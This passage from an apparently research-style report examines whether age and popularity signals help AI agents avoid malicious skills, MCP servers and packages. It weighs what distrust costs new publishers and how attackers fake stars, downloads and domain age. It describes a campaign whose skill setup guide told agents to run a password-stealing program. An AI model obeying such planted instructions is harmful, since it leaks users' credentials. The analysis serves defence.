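Pandey and colleagues compared the share of skills with signs of a threat across three levels of popularity. SkillsMP shows a project's GitHub stars, and ClawHub shows downloads.

| Popularity | SkillsMP (stars) | ClawHub (downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the range | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Middle | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Highest | 6.6% | 2.0% |

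Star counts did not clearly distinguish threatening ClawHub skills from harmless ones. Download counts did so only weakly. The figures imply that about 70% of the threatening skills and 55% of the harmless ones were in the lowest download group, so a low count has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Popularity may be more informative at the extremes, because the study deliberately left out the most popular skills and those that nobody uses. Its labels are also imperfect, since 16% of the verdicts changed when the researchers scanned 89 skills again.

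Popular skills can do more damage if something goes wrong. The share of skills rated at least moderate risk, a rating based mainly on what a skill could reach, rose from 62% in the least downloaded ClawHub group to 70% in the most downloaded.

Nobody appears to have compared the ages of malicious and harmless skills. The growth figures suggest that flagging every skill less than three months old would be of little use. If the number of skills grew ninefold in that time, eight out of nine were less than three months old, or at least new to the marketplace. A rule that flagged them all would have a likelihood ratio of at most 9/8, or about 1.13, even if it caught every malicious skill. Flagging only skills less than a day or a week old might work better.

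An agent would also struggle to look up a skill's history. Jia and colleagues found that 59% of skills share a name with another skill, and the contents nearly always differ. Only 20% state a version. The agent would have to identify a skill by its source repository and a hash of its contents, which would at least show whether the skill had changed.

The harmful part is often outside the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Checking the age of that download, or of the domain it comes from, may be more useful than checking the skill.

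Harmless skills can bring in dangerous packages in the same way. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that depended on axios, the package that attackers hijacked in March 2026, and 98% of them depended on it only through other skills. The instructions they inspected didn't specify a version of axios, so an agent that followed such instructions during the three-hour attack could have installed the malicious release, however old or popular the skill was.

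### Tool servers

Agents get many of their tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to software. A server might let an agent search a calendar or control a browser, for example. Stein found 19,388 public servers with 177,436 tools, and *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 servers.

Official servers, published by companies such as Google, Stripe and PayPal, provide about 5% of the tools in Stein's data but account for 45 million of the 78 million recorded downloads. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes earlier work which found that most MCP projects had fewer than ten stars on GitHub. A rule that flagged every project with so few stars would have a likelihood ratio below 2, even if it caught every malicious server.

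Newness may be a weak signal for servers too, because many appear and disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched the internet for active servers four times in July 2026. The number it could confirm fell by 36% (the paper gives 41.6%), from 464 to 296, in the roughly 72 hours between the last two searches. Some of the missing servers may only have been unreachable.

None of these studies gives the share of servers that are malicious. *My Credentials, Please* flagged 2,818 of the 4,292 servers it could analyse (66%) for potential vulnerabilities, but these are mostly honest mistakes. At least one malicious server, postmark-mcp, is well documented, and Jia and colleagues found that a public skill still referred to it in 2026. Without a count of malicious servers, nobody can say whether they differ from the rest in age or popularity.

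### Rarely used but legitimate APIs

The largest gap in the evidence is about accidental harm from agents using legitimate but rarely used APIs. Accidents are plausibly more common with these APIs because a model has probably seen fewer examples of how to call them, and fewer users have had the chance to find their faults. But nobody appears to have measured whether rarely used APIs cause more harm per call than common ones. A study would need complete logs, including the calls that went well, and a record of which calls did damage.

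Calls can be rare for very different reasons. Closing a company's bank account is rare because it is drastic, while looking up public holidays in Andorra is rare because few people need to. Some of the most destructive actions also use common commands. Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases, and deleting records is a routine operation.

It is easier to tell what a call can change than how rare it is. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by reading their descriptions once. 44 only read the user's own data, 24 changed something or acted on the outside world, and one fetched web pages. Fetching a page can send stolen data to an attacker's server in the page's address, even though it looks like reading. When the web tool was exempt from the full check along with the 44 read-only tools, the share of successful attacks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

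## What does it cost to distrust new and rare things?

Most people lose little by distrusting new and rare things, because they seldom need them. The distrust mainly hurts people who publish new software, programmers, and anyone whose work depends on something few others use. The harm also depends on whether the distrust ends by itself. Distrust of a new package can, because the package gets older even if nobody installs it. Distrust of a rare package can keep it rare, because it can't become popular until people or agents install it.

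### Microsoft's rule against unfamiliar programs

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, has an optional rule that stops unfamiliar programs from running. According to Microsoft's *Implement attack surface reduction rules*, a program has to meet one of three conditions:

- It is on at least 1,000 machines.
- It is at least 24 hours old.
- It is on a trusted list.

Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules deployment overview* repeats the figure of 1,000 machines but gives none for age. Administrators can't change the thresholds, because Microsoft sets them from worldwide data. They can only exempt particular files and folders.

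If the rule works as described, a rare program has to wait only a day, which is much milder than blocking every singleton file. The rule should still stop malware like the fake antivirus program of 2012, since no copy of that program was ever a day old.

Distrusting new programs also delays harmless ones. In the forum discussion *ASR rules and Cloud Delivered Protection*, someone testing the rule reported that Windows blocked small, newly made programs on the day they were created but let them run the next day. This fits the 24-hour threshold, although Microsoft's service may also have analysed the files overnight. Microsoft says its service usually recognises a new version of a familiar program but may block it temporarily after a major update.

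Having to wait a day to run a new program hardly matters if the program is finished, but it would make writing one almost impossible, because every build is a new file. An agent that normally builds and tests a program 20 times in an hour would need about 20 days if it had to wait for each build. Exempting the agent's working folder would remove the delay, but any malware that ended up in that folder could then run too.

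### Did the US defence department stop blocking?

The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Microsoft Defender Antivirus Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) sets out how US defence department computers should use Defender. In version 2, release 7 (January 2026), the title of one requirement said that Defender "must block" programs that fail Microsoft's test. Release 8 (April 2026) changed this to "must audit", which means that Defender should only record such programs.

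Only the wording changed, although this looks like a retreat. Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must block executable files from running* reproduces the instructions from release 7, which tell administrators to set the rule to 2. In Microsoft's list of codes, 1 means block and 2 means audit, so the setting doesn't match the title. Release 6 had the same mismatch, and DISA lists no change to the rule in release 9, published in July.

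The department's baseline has therefore specified audit mode since at least release 6. Read literally, it even forbids blocking, because DISA's check fails any computer with a value other than 2, the code for audit mode. This was probably deliberate, since DISA set some other rules to block in the same release.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes widely used security benchmarks, also recommends audit mode but accepts blocking. According to Tenable's copy of the benchmark, some organisations may find blocking too strict, while the audit log still gives useful information to staff who search for attacks. An organisation may need extra software to search the log, and the program has already run by the time anyone reads it.

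Not every government agrees. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) sets the same rule to "block" in its template for Windows computers. None of these bodies seems to have published how many harmless programs the rule stops, so it is hard to say which policy is better.

### Download warnings and small developers

Windows also has a reputation system for downloads, called SmartScreen. It checks the reputation of the file and its publisher, and shows a warning if neither is well enough known. Microsoft gives no exact threshold but says earning a reputation can take "several weeks and hundreds of clean installs".

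A small developer can take a long time to reach hundreds of installs. A program with 20 downloads a week would need 15 weeks to reach 300, even if the warning put nobody off. If the developer doesn't sign the program, the count starts again from zero with every new version. With a new version each month, none would get more than about 90 downloads before the next one replaced it, so the warning might never go away.

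A signature shows who published a file and lets a publisher's reputation carry over from one version to the next. Microsoft gives these prices:

| Option | Price | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Store, using its MSIX package format | Free | Developers worldwide |
| SignPath Foundation | Free | Open-source projects that qualify |
| Azure Artifact Signing | About $120 a year | Organisations in the US, Canada, the EU and the UK; individuals in the US and Canada |
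| Organisation-validated certificate | $150–300 a year | Developers worldwide |
| Extended-validation certificate | $400 or more a year | Developers worldwide |

Only publishing through the Microsoft Store avoids the SmartScreen warning from the first download. A new publisher who buys a certificate still has to build a reputation. Extended-validation certificates used to provide one immediately. Microsoft says this changed in 2024, while *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) dates the change to around 2019.

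These prices are small for a company, but someone who gives a program away has no income from it to cover them. The cheapest paid option is also unavailable to individual developers in most countries.

Even an established company can lose its reputation when it renews its certificate. *How can a small software publisher build SmartScreen reputation?* (it audiotranskription, 2026) describes a German company whose old certificate had a full reputation and whose installers passed antivirus checks. The new certificate used a new key, and Windows had been warning people about the installers for more than four months. In another discussion, *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, one developer was still waiting for the warnings to stop after seven weeks, and another reported that they had stopped after seven months. People post such complaints when something has gone wrong, so these waits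 may not be typical.

No published study appears to have measured how many users small developers lose because of these warnings. Google's 2012 figures suggest that Chrome flagged roughly 80,000 to 200,000 harmless downloads a day, but they don't show how many people then gave up on the download.

### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used a mathematical model to study whether online communities such as auction sites and support forums could avoid penalizing newcomers. People in these communities can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Attackers can do the same by registering a new package name or domain.

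In the model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see each name's history, but taking a new name is free.

The argument then goes as follows:

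1. If names were permanent, players could trust newcomers and punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round. Cheating would gain 1 extra point and then cost more than that, so everyone would cooperate.
2. When names are free, a cheat can take a new one and get the same trust as a real newcomer. Punishing old names therefore no longer deters cheating.
3. The players could agree that everyone will stop cooperating if anyone ever cheats. This deters cheating in theory, but one malicious player or one mistyped key would end all cooperation.
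4. A sturdier solution is to make being new unpleasant. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues.

The dues work if they cost a returning cheat at least as much as cheating gained. Suppose established players cheat newcomers in a share q of their meetings. In a large group where mistakes are rare, a player who starts again under a new name then expects to lose q(2 − α) points in the next round, compared with keeping the old name. The player has a 1 − α chance of still being there to pay. Since cheating gains 1 point, it stops being worthwhile when:

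q ≥ 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, q has to be at least 58%. The average score then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a fifth leave, the average score falls by about 11%, so distrust does more harm in a community with many newcomers. Honest newcomers lose more than the community as a whole. Each time a newcomer pays dues, the newcomer is 2 points worse off and the established player is 1 point better off, a net loss of 1 point.

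Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. As long as people can start again without penalty, newcomers have to be put at a disadvantage, and honest ones can't avoid it because they look just like returning cheats. In the same way, the German company's new key probably made it look like an unknown publisher.

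The proof doesn't show that any particular rule for software is good. The dues in the model last for one round, while a program may spend months earning a reputation. The dues also benefit established players, whereas a refused install benefits nobody except perhaps a competitor. The same amount of deterrence may therefore do more harm in software than in the model.

### Fees and once-in-a-lifetime identities

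A community can also charge a fee for each new name. Sharing the fees among its members avoids waste, but people who stay only briefly don't get their money back.

Fees also affect rich and poor people differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee large enough to stop a rich player from cheating would cost a poor one the equivalent of more than 100 points. But players stay for ten rounds on average and can expect only about 10 points in total, so the poor ones would never join.

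Developers pay a fee of this kind for signing certificates. In Trend Micro's 2014 data, two-thirds of malicious downloads had a valid signature, so the price evidently didn't deter many attackers.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a different remedy, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. It lets people commit to one name without revealing who they are. It could work like this for someone who publishes packages:

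1. The publisher creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing packages and a public one that lets others check the signatures.
2. The publisher disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, then sends it to an intermediary with proof of the publisher's real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has never had a certificate for the registry before, and signs the disguised key.
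4. The publisher removes the disguise, which leaves a certificate with the intermediary's signature. The intermediary knows that the person has a certificate but not which one.

Other people can trust a newcomer with such a certificate, because someone who cheats can't get another one. In the model, these certificates restore almost full cooperation without shutting out the poor.

In practice, the intermediary would need a reliable way to identify people worldwide, and criminals could pay others for their certificates. The scheme also wouldn't protect against stolen accounts. The malicious axios release, for example, would have had the real maintainer's good reputation.

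### What agents would lose

Distrusting rarely downloaded packages affects their publishers much more than it affects users. These packages make up more than nine-tenths of npm but only a tiny share of installs, so an agent that refused them would rarely have to change its plans. But the publishers of more than a million packages would lose it as a user.

Private packages are an obvious problem because they may have no public downloads, however many of a company's employees use them. An agent has to judge them by the company's records. It also has to check that they come from the company's own registry, to avoid dependency confusion.

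Research code often has few users. If someone asks an agent to reproduce the results of a new paper, the agent needs the researchers' code, which may be a week old and have a dozen users. A more popular package would be safer by these measures but wouldn't reproduce the results.

Some things stay rare because few people could ever need them. About 55,000 people live in the Faroe Islands, so a spelling checker for Faroese is unlikely to reach SpellBound's threshold of 15,000 downloads a week. Packages for programming languages with few users have the same problem. Comparing a package with others in its own registry would be fairer to them than using a fixed number, but the spelling checker would still look rare among packages for speakers of all languages.

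Sometimes the user needs a release that came out today, such as an urgent security fix. Or a company may change its API in the morning and publish a compatible package an hour later, and the user's program may not work at all until the agent can install that package. If the user maintains a package, the agent may have to test a release within minutes of publishing it.

Distrust of new things puts new libraries at the greatest disadvantage. An agent can usually finish a task with an older library, so the user may never notice that a better one existed.

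### Could newcomers be locked out?

If agents came to install most software and avoided anything unpopular, new packages might never become popular. This is an inference, since no study appears to have tracked whether agents' choices hold new packages back.

A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose agents refuse any package with fewer than T downloads a week, and agents make a share a of all installs. Until the package reaches the threshold, only people install it. To get past the threshold, it therefore needs enough appeal to attract this many weekly installs if agents had no such rule:

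T / (1 − a)

With a threshold of 1,000 weekly installs, a new package would need enough demand for 2,000 installs a week if agents made half of all installs, 10,000 if they made 90%, and 100,000 if they made 99%. If agents made every install, no new package could qualify.

In the model, every agent follows the rule and people don't copy agents' choices. If people did copy them, it would be even harder for new packages to become established. But the rule would hold new packages back less if users often asked for them by name, or if download counts included many downloads by bots.

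The indirect evidence is mixed. Older models favoured established libraries, but Claude Code's preference for Zustand over Redux suggests that newer tools can still be chosen.

An age rule doesn't create this trap. With a seven-day wait, a new package loses one week of installs by agents, whether agents make 10% of installs or all of them. This is a good reason to prefer an age rule to a popularity rule where both would catch the same attacks, though a package nobody has used may have had little scrutiny by the end of the week.

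### Is it cheaper to ask a person?

If an agent asks the user before installing a new or rare package, it can still install a harmless one once the user agrees. But each question takes time, and people may stop paying attention if nearly every question is about something harmless.

In the invented registry, where 1.6% of flagged packages were harmful, a user who checked every flagged package would look at about 63 for each harmful one. At two minutes each, that is about two hours of work. The user would also have to be paying attention when the harmful one came up, even though always clicking "yes" would be right more than 98% of the time.

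How often people continue past a warning depends greatly on the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a website's security certificate. Many certificate warnings come from badly configured websites, so people may have learned to expect false alarms. These figures don't show how many people read the warnings, since someone can read one carefully and still continue.

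Agents can prompt users for approval much more often than browsers do. In Shan's experiment, the sessions that required approval averaged 4.7 requests each, so a user who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would answer about 94 requests. If 98% of them were false alarms, as in the invented registry, the user would probably stop taking them seriously, since the operators in the research Axelsson cites usually did so by the time half of their alarms were false.

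False alarms can also make people less likely to heed real warnings. Microsoft suggests that developers tell their early users to expect a SmartScreen warning and to continue only after checking the publisher and the source of the download. This is sensible advice for honest developers, but criminals can also tell their victims to expect the warning.

Asking the user is most useful when they know something the agent can't look up. For example, a user can easily say whether an unfamiliar package belongs to their company or whether a colleague recommended it. But if the agent found the package itself, the user may know no more about it than the agent does, and a "yes" then adds almost no evidence that the package is safe.

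## How can attackers make harmful things look old and popular?

Attackers can fake popularity within hours, often for free, because anyone can generate downloads or open new accounts. Age is harder to fake, but an attacker can wait, buy an expired domain or take over a name that already has a history. The age of the malicious version itself is the hardest to fake, because the malware has to sit in public while it ages.

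### Borrowing another project's reputation

The easiest method is to claim somebody else's reputation. A package's page can link to any code repository, and some sites that rate packages copy the repository's stars and contributor count without checking that the repository belongs to the package. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in SourceRank, a score that adds up 18 facts about a package. A false link can improve five of the 18.

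A dataset of packages uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024 includes 214 malicious ones. Fifteen of these (7%) linked to a legitimate project's repository. Those 15 had an average score of 10, compared with 3.46 for malicious packages in general and 7.75 for harmless ones, so they looked better than the average harmless package. Three of them linked to a template with more than 5,000 stars that PyPI's maintainers provide for new developers.

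An attacker can also copy a whole project. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes the discovery of a copy of Orchid's own GitHub project. The copy included the full history of changes and named Orchid as a contributor, but the attacker had added a link to a zip file. Orchid then wrote a script that found 10,000 repositories following the same pattern. GitHub took about six weeks to remove the first two that Orchid reported.

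Montaruli and colleagues suggest checking that a package's files and release dates match those in the repository it links to. This would catch most false links, but a package built from a copied repository would pass. A repository's creation date is a better guide to a copy's age than its commit history, because copied commits keep their original dates.

### Inflating download counts

The npm package ambar-src had more than 30,000 downloads before it contained any malware. Tenable reports that the attackers published 428 harmless versions in two hours, and that mirrors and scanners automatically downloaded each one. Three days later, the attackers added the malicious code. The package eventually had 724 versions and about 50,000 downloads.

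That is about 70 downloads per version, within the range of 60 to 100 that Eriksen attributes to scanners and mirrors. The package may therefore have had no real users, even though it had twice the 15,000 weekly downloads that SpellBound, the typosquatting detector, required to treat a package as popular.

Dividing downloads by versions would have exposed ambar-src, but not express-exp, which had only one version. McCarty found in *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* that this malicious package got 451,019 downloads on its first day in April 2025 and 4.5 million over the following week. The same account had published nine other packages with the same malware, none of which had more than 142 downloads that week.

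McCarty couldn't confirm how the attacker inflated the count. Doing so may not have been difficult, since Tenable generated 17,000 downloads of a test package in about an hour with an ordinary office laptop. At that rate, one laptop would need 11 days to reach 4.5 million.

Tenable recommends ignoring download counts and waiting three or four days before installing anything new. The wait has to apply to each version, because ambar-src was already three days old when it became malicious.

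### Buying stars

GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and many developers use the number of stars to choose software. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

- An account starred one repository and then did almost nothing else.
- A group of at least 50 accounts starred at least ten of the same repositories, and each repository got at least 25 of those stars within 30 days.

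They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some were on well-known projects that had probably not paid for them. Fake accounts may star famous repositories to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than half of one month's stars and more than a tenth of all their stars. That left 3.81 million stars on 18,617 repositories. At the peak in July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign.

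These totals can't be exact, because outsiders can't prove that a star is fake. To check their method, the researchers applied it to a known malware campaign and found 81% of its repositories. They also found that 90% of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

The link to malware is strong but partly indirect. Many of the missing repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most spread malware. They couldn't check the repositories' contents, which the public records don't preserve. In a random sample of the repositories that remained, 31% were spam or phishing. Others looked like real projects seeking publicity, many in AI or cryptocurrency.

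Agents that install packages from a registry will rarely encounter this problem. Only 229 of the repositories had packages in a registry. When a security company added a warning for fake stars, it found them in 283 of two million lists of its customers' software components. Agents that download code directly from GitHub are more exposed.

Attackers still use stars to make malicious repositories look popular. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* ("A new malicious repository every 30 seconds"), describes a campaign against gamers on GitHub and Hugging Face that used hundreds of thousands of stars. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* reports that on 30 November 2026, nine fake versions of popular AI tools reached GitHub's lists of popular projects with the help of bought stars.

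Sellers charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star in July 2024, but the stars may not persuade many people. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages to receive extra stars. Acquaintances starred all 100, and the researchers bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads. They also raised the median download count of a random set of packages from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect.

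Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect, and an attacker might buy far more stars. The results also may not apply to agents. A developer may ignore a star count, but an agent with a rule to trust anything above 1,000 stars would trust a harmful project whenever an attacker spent $100 on stars for it.

One defence is to check for activity other than stars. InsiderLLM advises readers to distrust repositories that have hundreds of stars but no watchers (users who have asked for notifications about a project). But attackers can fake other activity too. About 7% of the accounts in He and colleagues' data mostly starred and copied repositories, probably because some sellers offer both services.

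### Why counts are weak when identities are free

Stars and downloads share a weakness that Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed in 2002. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two strangers on a network were really different if no trusted authority checked identities. The argument goes as follows:

1. The only direct test is to give each stranger a task so demanding that nobody could do two at once.
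2. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants.
3. Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can pass it under one name after another, without limit.
4. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker with q false identities can use them to admit any number of others.

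npm sets no such test before it counts a download, and GitHub accounts are free. Even if npm asked every user's computer to solve a puzzle, the puzzle would have to be easy enough for an old laptop. An attacker with a thousand times as much computing power could then pass as a thousand users.

A better measure of a package's popularity is the number of distinct packages or projects that depend on it. Montaruli and colleagues consider this one of the hardest facts to fake. Data from He and colleagues support this view. Of the 738 registry packages linked to fake-star campaigns, 70% had no other package depending on them, although the median number of stars was 380.

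Step 4 applies to dependents too, because an attacker can publish packages that depend on one another. OffSeq's *Over 67,000 Fake npm Packages Flood Registry in Worm-Like Spam Attack* describes a large campaign that did this. A registry could count only dependents that have different owners and their own reputations, but it would have to start from some packages it already trusts. In effect, it would become the authority that Douceur says is necessary. Many legitimate packages would also score zero, especially new ones and tools that people run directly.

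### Buying or taking over something old

An attacker can get an old domain for little more than the registration fee by registering one and leaving it unused. A tenth of attackers' domains were over 403 days old when VirusTotal first recorded them. Some of their owners may have waited on purpose, but we can't tell how many from the delay alone.

Attackers can get an old-looking domain faster by buying an expired one. The express-exp malware came from a domain that somebody had held for several years until 2023. A new owner registered it on 4 April 2025, the same day the package came out. The domain's registration date was new, but older DNS records still made it look years old.

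An expired domain can also give its buyer control of established packages. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, lets whoever proves ownership of example.com publish packages under the prefix com.example, and doesn't check again. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) found that for 15% of these prefixes, the domain had expired or changed owners since the check. In 214 cases, someone published under the prefix after the domain had been registered again. The publisher may have been the original owner, who keeps the right to publish, so these cases are not necessarily attacks.

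npm has a similar weakness in maintainers' email addresses with expired domains, as mentioned earlier. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found that the maintainers with such addresses owned 8,494 packages, about 0.5% of the registry. These packages averaged 53,000 downloads a year, so many had real users. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would prevent this takeover.

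Sometimes a project's name becomes available for someone else to take. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives the example of go-bindata, which its owner deleted and whose name somebody else then took over. Projects that still referred to the old name would then get whatever the new owner published.

The main defence is to restart an item's age whenever its owner changes. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues compared several systems that tie names or certificates to domains, and the results depended on how often each system checked ownership:

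| When the system checks who owns the domain | Share of links that outlived the ownership |
|---|---|
| Once (a cryptocurrency naming system) | 24% |
| Once (Maven Central) | 15% |
| At each renewal (website security certificates, new domains) | 2.7% |
| At every use (a newer version of the cryptocurrency system) | None |

Even constant checks would miss a change of control that leaves the registered owner the same. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention an attacker who bought a company whose WordPress plugins had more than 20,000 active installations, then published versions with a backdoor. Resetting the measured age after a change of owner also penalises honest handovers, such as a retiring volunteer passing a project to a colleague.

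### Earning trust and then betraying it

Becoming a trusted maintainer is the method that takes the most effort. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) warned that an attacker might persuade a package's maintainers to add them to the team. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) blamed such takeovers on registries and maintainers automatically trusting new owners.

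The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a Linux compression tool, first built a record of useful work. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021. Several accounts with little other history pressed the maintainer to accept more help, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. The first release with the backdoor came out in February 2024. A rule that treated new maintainers as a risk would have covered that release only if it applied for about 11 months after they started publishing.

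A campaign against AI agents in 2026 took only nine days to turn malicious. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructed what happened:

- **2 July:** An attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name and registered a lookalike domain.
- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a public marketplace. Their instructions were still harmless.
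- **11 July:** The attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list that day.
- **2 August:** The marketplace and GitHub removed the skills after Zenity reported them.

By then, the marketplace showed 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. The number of victims is unknown and may be much smaller. Several of the skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, so if people usually installed about six together, the total would come from roughly 280,000 installs of the set. One user or agent could also have installed them many times.

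The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, and researchers spotted each within two hours. The skills stayed up for 22 days after becoming malicious, so waiting is much less effective in a marketplace where nobody finds malware quickly. A seven-day wait after each change would have protected an agent only until 18 July. A check for domains less than 30 days old would have worked better, because the lookalike domain did not reach that age until 1 August.

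Zenity (2026) also reports that a malicious skill went undetected for several months, passed 250,000 installs and became one of a marketplace's top 150. An agent that checked only age and popularity would have accepted it. Zenity sells security products for agents, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out, but archived pages confirm that the Paperclip copies were trending.

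If a check judges the age of each version separately from the age of the name, an attacker can't use a harmless history to hide a sudden change. But the check can miss a harmful part stored elsewhere. For example, the Paperclip guide fetched its program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace the program without changing the skill.

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account gains the same trust without years of work. A registry can let each project specify the one automated process allowed to publish its releases. Santos-Grueiro calculated that such a rule would have blocked the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 that they published after taking over an account.

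### When thousands of agents make the same choice

Downloads by agents can mislead even if nobody fakes them. A download count is good evidence when it combines many separate decisions, but agents that use the same model tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes. The repeated tests of invented names showed that a model can produce the same wrong name every time it gets the same prompt, so thousands of downloads of that name could come from one error, without any human judgement.

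A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much this matters:

effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between two agents' choices, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose 10,000 agents have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as ten independent agents. Another 10,000 would add almost no information, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

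Eriksen's experiment with unclaimed npm names shows that mistakes can produce many downloads. Eriksen's company registered 128 package names that appeared in instructions but nobody had published. The packages received 121,539 downloads in seven months, 79% of which went to just three of them. One, openapi-generator-cli, had 3,994 downloads in a week, far above the 350 that could indicate real use. Eriksen doesn't say how many downloads came from agents, and automated builds may account for many. But few can reflect a considered choice of the package, because the people and programs that ran the command wanted a different one.

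If agents use download counts to decide what to trust, they can reinforce each other's errors. Some agents install a package because their model invented its name, and others then trust it because so many agents have installed it. The extra installs may add little scrutiny, since agents with the same model are likely to miss the same warning signs.

Registries could reduce the problem by reporting agents' downloads separately. PyPI's logs record which program fetched each package, and Shen and Sood used them to exclude downloads by known bots. But an agent usually installs packages with the same program as a person, so registries can't reliably tell them apart from the logs. Agents could identify themselves, but an attacker's agents wouldn't have to. Counting the distinct projects that use a package would reduce the effect of repeated downloads, but it would help less if agents running the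 same model had written most of those projects.

### What each signal costs to fake

| Signal | How attackers have faked it | Cost | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linked repository's stars and contributors | Linking to someone else's project | Nothing | Whether the package matches the repository |
| A long history of changes | Copying a repository | Almost nothing | When someone created the repository |
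| Download count | Automated downloads | A few hours or days | Distinct dependents |
| Stars on the attacker's own repository | Buying them | From $0.10 each | Other activity, such as watchers and bug reports |
| Number of dependents | Publishing packages that depend on one another | The work of creating them | Dependents with different owners and their own reputation |
| Age of a name or domain | Waiting, or taking over an old one | Months, or little more than a registration fee | Time since the owner last changed |
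| A trusted maintainer | Joining the project, or stealing an account | More than two years for XZ Utils, much less for a theft | Age of the version |
| Age of a version | Leaving the malware in public | A risk of discovery every day | Inspection of the code |

The money or effort required varies even within a row, but the order suggests that age is usually better evidence than popularity. Version age has a particular advantage because an attacker can't build it up with harmless content and add the malware later, unless the version downloads its harmful part from somewhere else.

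### Does a signal that is easy to fake still help?

Download counts are easy to fake, but many attackers don't bother. Only one of the ten packages in the express-exp campaign had an inflated count. Counts may therefore be more useful than signalling theory implies. As Shen and Sood summarise it, the theory holds that a signal is informative only if it is costly or difficult to produce without the quality it represents.

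In the invented registry from earlier, the rule flagged 80 of 100 harmful packages and 5% of harmless ones. If attackers inflated the downloads of half of those 80 packages enough to escape the rule, it would flag only 40, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 8. The chance that an unflagged package is harmful would triple, from about 0.02% to 0.06%. A low download count would still be a warning, though a weaker one, and a high count would be less reassuring.

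Careless faking can make an attack easier to detect. A nine-day-old package with millions of downloads is more suspicious than one with forty, because hardly any legitimate package grows that fast.

Raising costs affects some attackers more than others. At ten cents a star, buying 100 stars for one repository costs $10, but doing the same for 10,000 repositories costs $100,000. An attacker who floods GitHub with copies might have to change tactics, while one who hopes to steal a company's cloud passwords would hardly notice the expense.

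A minimum age delays attackers only once if they can prepare in advance. An attacker who registers new names every month has to wait six months for the first batch to pass a six-month rule, but after that another batch passes every month. Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later use like this. The rule still stops attacks that depend on a recent event, such as a fake version of a tool released last week, and it gives registries six months to find the reserved names.

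## How should an agent act on these signals?

The best response to a new or rare item depends on both the probability of harm and what is at stake. A delay that barely disrupts the work can be worthwhile when that probability is 1%, and refusing can be a mistake at 4% if it would disrupt the work badly. Checks built into the harness are more reliable than instructions to the model, and limiting what an agent can access reduces the damage from anything the checks miss.

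### When is it worth stopping?

Suppose an item has a probability p of being harmful. If the agent lets a harmful item through, the user loses L. If the agent stops a harmless one, the user loses C, perhaps in time spent finding a replacement. Stopping pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the expected cost of stopping by mistake:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

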